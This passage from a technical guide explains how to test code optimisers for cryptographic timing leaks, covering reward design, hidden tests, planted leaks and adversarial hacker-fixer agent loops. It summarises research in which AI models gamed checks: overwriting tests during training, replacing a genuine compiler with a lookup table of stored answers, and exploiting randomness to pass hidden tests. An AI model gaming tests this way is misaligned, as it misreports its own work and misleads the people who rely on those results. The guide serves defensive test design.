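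Gerlach and colleagues found a way to cover such instructions without changing the analysis tool. They first time each kind of instruction on fixed and random operands and compare the times with the t test used in leak testing. If the times differ, they insert code before that instruction that branches and reads memory according to its operands. An ordinary tool then flags the inserted code whenever an operand depends on a secret. On an Intel i9-12900K, the method exposed secret-dependent shift instructions in OpenSSL's implementation of the RC5 cipher. The inserted code is only for analysis, so the timing test should use the original binary.

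Hertzbleed, a leak through the data-dependent changes in clock frequency mentioned earlier, is harder to cover with rules. The effect depends partly on how many bits of the values are 1. A calculation of 3 million cycles takes 1 millisecond at 3 GHz and about 3.3 microseconds longer at 2.99 GHz, even if the instructions and addresses are the same. A rule against this would have to forbid almost all calculation with secrets, so the defence has to come from the processor's settings or from changes to the algorithm that hide the values.

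TIMECOP, Binsec/Rel2, DALC-CT and VellSSLH work on programs for ordinary processors, not graphics processors. Valgrind can follow the part of a program that prepares data and launches a kernel, but not the kernel itself, so a tool that tracks secrets would have to work on the kernel's own machine code. The model would also need to change, because a graphics processor runs threads in groups and combines their memory requests when the addresses are close together. Timing therefore depends on how the addresses in a group relate to one another. Without such a tool, a tester has to rely more on manual review, hardware counters and timing for a kernel that handles secrets.

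### Timing code that has passed inspection

Timing tests remain necessary because they measure the real processor, including effects that no rule describes. Adjonyo and colleagues recommend fixing the violations that inspection finds, then running statistical timing tests on the target hardware. If a timing test finds a difference in code that the other tools accept, either the model of leakage is incomplete or the test harness is biased.

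To find the cause of a timing difference, the tester can first replace the candidate with a dummy routine that does the same work for every input. If the difference remains, the harness is causing it. If it disappears, the tester can compare cycle counts with elapsed time. A difference in elapsed time alone suggests that the clock frequency is changing, as in Hertzbleed. A difference in cycles suggests a variable-time instruction or a cache effect, and the tester can time the candidate's instructions separately to look for the cause. Once the tester knows the cause, they can add it to the inspection tool's rules so that the tool checks every later candidate for it, including on inputs that the leak test never tries.

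## Using the test as a reward and measuring what it misses

Developers usually run a leak test a few times on code they have already written, but an optimiser can run the same test on thousands of candidates. If each leaking candidate has a 1% chance of passing, then out of 500 independent leaking candidates, five will pass on average, and the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

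How far a tester can trust a pass also depends on how often the optimiser writes safe code. Let p be the share of candidates without a leak, τ the probability that one of these passes, and f the probability that a leaking candidate passes. The share of passing candidates without a leak is then

pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f).

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates never does better than this, however many it draws. If 10% of candidates have no leak, and the test passes 99% of those (τ) and 1% of the leaky ones (f), one passing candidate in twelve leaks.

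An optimiser picks the fastest candidate, so its success rate depends on how many of the top-scoring candidates are safe. Candidates with leaks that save time tend to be among the top scorers.

A pass is less trustworthy after a long search. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) presents a model in which each rejected attempt makes it more likely that the task is too hard for the generator, so an answer accepted late is more likely to be wrong. If an optimiser has failed a thousand times to reach some speed with safe code, the first candidate that reaches that speed and passes the timing-leak test deserves extra suspicion.

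### What retesting can fix

Retesting works well for catching leaky candidates that passed by chance. If a leaky candidate has a 1% chance of passing each test, it passes two independent tests 0.01% of the time. But if no test input triggers the leak, the candidate passes every time.

The table shows the probability that at least one of 500 leaking candidates passes every test. In the last column, 0.5% of the candidates have leaks in a blind spot and always pass, while each of the others has a 0.5% chance of passing each test.

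| Tests each candidate must pass | All misses are bad luck | Half the misses come from a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 92% |

The two columns start from the same miss rate, so a tester who knows only that rate can't tell which column applies. To find out, the tester can repeatedly retest known leaks that passed once. If they keep passing, the test has a blind spot.

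Iyengar's evidence on repeated checks comes from AI judges marking answers to maths problems. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges, so asking another judge mostly repeated the mistake. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking the same candidate repeatedly and independently, which makes the verdict more reliable, from drawing different candidates, which is a search and doesn't make the checker more reliable.

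If a tester draws the input classes for each test at random from a large pool, repeated tests can catch some leaks that a fixed set of classes would always miss. Suppose the pool has ten classes, only one of which reveals a certain leak, and each test uses three. A single test has a 30% chance of including the right class, but ten tests have a 97% chance of including it at least once. If all ten tests used the same three classes, they could all miss the leak.

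### Subtracting a leak score

One way to put the test into the reward is to subtract a leak score from the score for speed:

R = c × s − λL

Here c is 1 for correct output, s is the speed relative to the reference, L could be the size of the t statistic, and λ sets how heavily a leak is penalised. Suppose a constant-time candidate has a speed of 1.5 and a t of 1, and a leaking one has a speed of 2.5 and a t of 8. With λ at 0.1, their rewards are 1.4 and 1.7, so the optimiser selects the leaking candidate.

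Raising λ to 0.3 reverses the order, but then anything that lowers t raises the reward, including added noise and padding that leave the leak in place. The optimiser also gets a graded signal after every edit, which indicates when a leaking candidate is getting closer to passing.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested similar penalties. They trained a small language model on coding problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests, and penalised it whenever a detector flagged cheating. One detector was an AI judge and another read the model's internal activations. With either detector, the model was still cheating at the end of most training runs.

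They also simulated detectors of known accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. Detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as the real ones or better, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn, but most of a leak test's errors do, because it misses certain kinds of leak. Its accuracy before the search begins therefore probably overstates its accuracy during the search.

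### A pass-or-fail gate

With the reward R = c × ℓ × s, where ℓ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a leaking candidate gets no reward unless it passes. If the reward is used to train a model, the average reward over many attempts matters. Leaking code that runs twice as fast as safe code therefore has a higher average reward only if it passes more than half as often. A test with a miss rate of 1% gives such code a lower average reward than safe code, unless the leak is of a kind the test can't detect, in which case the code passes every time and keeps its full reward.

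A search that keeps the best candidate can keep leaky code after one lucky pass, even if that code would usually fail the test. The harness should therefore retest each new leader on fresh inputs before the optimiser builds on it.

A gate makes rewards sparser, which can hinder training. Chambon and colleagues found that sparse rewards and timing noise could leave the generated programs barely faster than before. They used an offline simulator to pick promising reward designs before training. A tester could do the same with a leak gate, and include known leaks in the simulation to find out which designs favour leaky code.

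The tester could also cap the speed score at a level that good constant-time code can reach. Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems to the training set reduced cheating. By analogy, an optimiser that can earn full marks with constant-time code has less to gain from a leak. The drawback is that the optimiser then has no reason to look for faster code, even if that code is safe.

### What undisclosed tests have revealed

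A third design adds tests that are hidden from the optimiser and run only at the end. *SpecBench* shows how much visible and hidden scores can differ. Coding agents built 30 kinds of software using visible tests of single features, and the researchers then ran hidden tests that combined those features. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search replaced it with a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

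The same paper includes an earlier experiment on graphics-processor code, in which 73.8% of optimisations improved the visible score but not the hidden one. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4% after 10 steps of search to 57.8% after 100. Not all of this was cheating, because the hidden score was the training speed of a whole AI model, and a real improvement to one small part may not speed up the whole model.

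Making the visible tests more thorough cut the gap for a database from 35 percentage points to 9, but widened it for the C compiler by 25 points. Even a large test suite can leave out a whole kind of input. A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, because the suite used to develop it contained only valid ones. Similarly, a leak test that never sends malformed messages will miss any leak that only those messages trigger.

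KernelBench-Verified, by Zhang and colleagues, introduced both hidden tests and a fairer baseline. Together they cut GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch, the standard software, from 1.43 times to 0.88. Most of that drop came from the new baseline, which let PyTorch use a faster number format that the hardware supports. The hidden tests had their largest effect on problems with a single operation, where they alone cut the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. On chains of operations, the new baseline cut it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then cut it to 0.85. Some of the programs that failed the hidden tests contained ordinary numerical errors, not shortcuts.

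Zhang and colleagues then had two AI judges read the code of the 453 programs that had passed the hidden tests and still beat PyTorch. After a manual review, they counted four as genuine hacks. One of the four multiplied each row of a table by the wrong label. The labels and the table were both random, so the average came out nearly the same, even when the hidden tests scaled or negated the inputs. The program relied on this randomness, which all the hidden tests preserved.

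The four hacks disappeared when the researchers removed the test inputs and settings from the prompt and regenerated the programs. But they warn that a model could anticipate a fixed set of hidden tests, or adapt to them if it learns which one it failed. For leak tests, the undisclosed input classes should therefore differ in kind from the visible ones, and the optimiser shouldn't learn which class revealed a leak.

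### Reusing a hidden test safely

A hidden test loses value once its results influence what the optimiser tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using data that contained no pattern. They generated 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for a hidden "holdout" set. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into one predictor. The predictor was right 63% of the time on the holdout set, but no predictor could do better than 50% on new data.

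Their remedy, called Thresholdout, controls access to the holdout set. For each question, it compares the average in the training data with the average in the holdout data.

- If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that they agree.
- If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a budget B.
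- When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With suitable settings, all the answers are probably within a chosen distance of the truth until the budget runs out. The required holdout set size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, and roughly with the square root of B. In the experiment above, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, though with looser settings than the proof requires.

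Thresholdout answers questions about averages of numbers between 0 and 1, so it doesn't fit running times directly. Dwork and colleagues also give a rule that suits a pass-or-fail test better. If a leaking candidate would pass with probability β on fresh hidden data, and the answers so far could have come out in ℓ different ways, then it passes on the reused data with probability at most ℓβ.

This is a strong argument for replacing hidden inputs as soon as any candidate fails on them. Every earlier answer on the current inputs must then have been a pass, so there is only one possible history, ℓ is 1, and the miss probability is no higher than with fresh inputs. If the tester instead tolerates three failures, the 99 answers before the 100th candidate could have come out in 161,800 ways. With a miss probability of one in a million on fresh inputs, the upper bound for the 100th candidate is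 then 16%. The true probability is probably much lower, but the bound no longer guarantees that it is small.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018) also describes a method that releases only yes-or-no answers, which lets it handle a wider range of hypotheses than Thresholdout. All these guarantees cover only the distribution that the hidden data came from, so if no input in that distribution triggers a leak, β is 1 and the limit is useless.

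### Planting leaks to measure the miss rate

To measure how often a test misses leaks, an evaluator can put known leaks into constant-time programs, submit these programs like ordinary candidates, and count how many pass. The batch should also contain clean programs, to measure false alarms, and the people running the test shouldn't know which programs leak. Before submitting the batch, the evaluator should confirm that each planted leak is real, for example with a very long measurement that targets it, because the compiler may have removed it.

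The leaks should vary in at least four ways.

| What to vary | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Size | 1, 3, 10 or 100 nanoseconds |
| Rarity | Every run, 1 run in 10, or 1 in 512 |
| Input condition | The leak depends on the key, a nonce, the message length or an earlier request |
| Visibility to the clock | The leak appears in average times, only in the slowest runs, or only under load |

If a test catches all 300 planted leaks, its miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. A single miss raises the limit to about 1.6%. These limits apply only to leaks like those planted, in the same proportions. If 250 of the 300 were large and frequent, the result mostly describes large, frequent leaks.

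The table has 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 combinations, so 300 leaks provide about two of each. Catching both leaks in a combination shows only that its miss rate is below 78%. It is better to use fewer combinations with more leaks in each and report the results separately.

Planted leaks also help check the harness. With noise of 100 cycles, a threshold of 4.5 and 669,000 measurements per class, the sample-size formula predicts a test will miss about 95% of half-cycle leaks, 10% of one-cycle leaks and almost no two-cycle leaks. If the test instead misses 40% of the one-cycle leaks, the noise is greater than the tester assumed or the harness is masking part of the timing difference.

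Testers tend to plant the leaks they have already thought of, and those are the ones their test is most likely to catch. They can also plant past leaks, such as KyberSlash, OpenSSL's inverted nonce, and those that compilers have introduced into real libraries, and ask someone who hasn't seen the test to plant more. Accuracy before training predicted little in Wong and colleagues' experiments, so after the search testers should repeat the measurement with leaks from the optimiser's rejected candidates.

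A miss-rate limit of 1% is too high for a test that judges a whole search. As calculated above, a test with that miss rate lets at least one of 500 leaking candidates through 99.3% of the time. Reducing that probability to 5% requires a miss rate of about 0.01%, and demonstrating such a rate means catching about 30,000 planted leaks without a miss. Running a second, undisclosed test on a few finalists takes far less work. With three finalists and a miss rate of 1%, at most 3% of searches would release a leak.

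That calculation requires the second test's miss rate on leaks *that the first test missed*. These are mostly of kinds the first test is bad at detecting, and a similar test will miss many of them too. The tester should therefore measure the second test on planted leaks that the first one missed.

### Using AI agents to attack and repair the test

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* describes a way to find blind spots the tester didn't think of. It uses three AI agents: a hacker that tries to pass a benchmark's tests without doing the task, a fixer that repairs the tests, and a solver that does the task as intended.

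1. Before the loop begins, the solver gets up to four attempts at the task with the original tests. If it never passes, the researchers exclude the task.
2. The hacker gets up to three attempts, and later ones include a summary of what failed before. If all three fail, the loop ends.
3. The fixer receives the successful hack and edits a copy of the tests to block it. It can also decide that the hack was a legitimate solution.
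4. The solver attempts the task with the edited tests. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and the fixer tries again with a record of the failure.
5. The loop returns to step 2, for up to ten rounds.

For the first eight rounds, the hacker can read the tests' source code, which helps it find flaws it would rarely find by guessing. After that, it works without seeing the tests' source code, as an ordinary optimiser would. Fixers working on different tasks also share repairs that apply to all the tasks.

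The researchers ran the loop with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and then had a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack the repaired tests.

| Measure | KernelBench | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks based on published exploits | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Success of attacks without hints | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Honest solutions accepted | 98% → 98%, after a correction | 76% → 65% |

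KernelBench is the easier case because all the tasks the researchers hardened share one testing procedure. Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has much more varied tests, and the published exploits against it came from people.

The correction in the table shows why the solver matters. On KernelBench, the researchers saved money by using a fixed reference solution instead of an AI solver. The reference didn't use the standard PyTorch function for loading custom code, so the loop didn't detect a problem when the fixer blocked that function. The final tests stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. The researchers then had the fixer relax two of the rules, which brought honest solutions back to 98% without letting any attacks succeed. When they relaxed the same rules in the version from the fifth round, the success rate of hinted attacks rose from 5% to 41%. Anyone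 who loosens a test should therefore rerun all the old attacks.

The loop can repair only flaws that the hacker finds. Some tasks also can't be repaired by changing the test. For example, one task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. Similarly, if a leak test's clock never registers the difference, changing the threshold won't help, and the test needs a different measurement.

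### Adapting the loop to timing leaks

A benchmark hack is fairly easy to recognise because the program doesn't do the task, but a leaking candidate does, so the hacker has to prove that the leak exists. It could submit a second program that tries to tell which of two secrets the candidate is using, with only the access a real observer would have. If that program is right in at least 70 of 100 trials with fresh secrets, the leak is almost certainly real, since guessing would do that well only about 4 times in 100,000.

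Leak test results also vary randomly between runs, so a single pass by leaky code doesn't prove that the test has a flaw to repair. The loop should rerun the test about ten more times on each successful attack. If the code passes only once or twice, the test needs more measurements. If it passes nearly every time, the fixer should add an input class, a hardware counter or a different statistic.

The solver would supply constant-time programs that must still pass. One reference is not enough, as KernelBench showed, so the set should include fast programs written in different styles and built with different compilers. Otherwise, the fixer could reject every real optimisation. Each new check adds some risk of false alarms, so the loop should measure the false-alarm rate after every edit.

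Such a loop would produce a collection of code with leaks that are hard to detect. The tester should run the loop on an isolated machine with throwaway keys, and keep the code out of both the optimiser's training data and the product.

### A worked acceptance procedure

Suppose an optimiser is speeding up the routine that inverts the nonce in P-521 signatures. One run takes about 20 microseconds, with noise of 200 nanoseconds. Before the search, the tester marks the nonce and its inverse as secret, sets Δ at 1 nanosecond, and decides that three finalists will reach the last test. The tester prepares eight pairs of input classes for the gate, using aimed sampling for conditions such as a zero top word. A colleague prepares twelve more pairs and hides them from everyone working on the optimiser.

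| Step | Check | Runs per candidate | What the optimiser learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct output on fresh inputs, with no use of clocks, files or threads | A few thousand | The result and the reason |
| 2 | An inspection tool finds no secret-dependent branch, address or slow instruction in the compiled binary | A few | The result and the reason |
| 3 | The gate, in an isolated harness that also measures speed | 150,000 (3 seconds) | Pass or fail, and the speed after a pass |
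| 4 | The final test of three finalists, with all twenty pairs | 138 million (46 minutes) | Nothing |
| 5 | A second inspection tool, a human review and a trial inside the real application | As needed | Nothing |

The cheap checks come first because they remove most bad candidates before any long measurement. Step 2 examines the same binary that will ship.

The gate looks for leaks of 20 nanoseconds or more. For a detection rate of 99% at a threshold of 4.5, it needs

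n = 2 × 200² × (4.5 + 2.33)² / 20² ≈ 9,300 measurements per class,

or about 150,000 for sixteen classes. Testing 2,000 candidates takes 100 minutes. Smaller leaks will often get through the gate, so the final test has to be much stricter.

In the final test, each finalist has to prove its case. For all twenty pairs, the measured difference plus 3.09 standard errors must be less than 1 nanosecond. A candidate with a true difference of 1 nanosecond or more in any pair then passes at most 0.1% of the time, or 0.3% for three finalists together. The test should also pass about 99% of candidates without a leak, and for that Δ has to be 6.57 standard errors:

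n = 2 × 200² × 6.57² / 1² ≈ 3.45 million measurements per class

These numbers assume independent measurements and compare only averages, so the tester should run a pilot first and compare high quantiles as well.

Before the search, the tester also puts at least 300 planted leaks through the final test, including some that the gate missed. That takes up to 230 hours on one machine, or about a day on ten identical ones. During the search, the tester adds a few planted leaks to the stream of candidates. If the gate misses one that it should have caught, the search stops until the tester has found the cause and retested every candidate that passed since the last successful check.

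The tester should refuse a finalist in any of these cases:

- It fails any pair of input classes, even if it passes when the tester runs the test again.
- The result is still inconclusive when the measurement budget runs out.
- Part of the binary never ran during testing, or the inspection tools couldn't analyse it, and nobody has reviewed that part separately.
- Nearly identical earlier versions failed the gate, and nobody can explain which change removed the leak.
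- It is faster than the reference for reasons that the reviewer can't find in the code.

The tester chooses all three finalists before running the final test on any of them, so the results can't influence the choice. If more than one passes every step, the tester releases the fastest. If none does, the tester keeps the reference and doesn't move on to the fourth-fastest candidate, because working down the list would turn the final test into another stage of the search. A new search needs a new set of undisclosed input classes.
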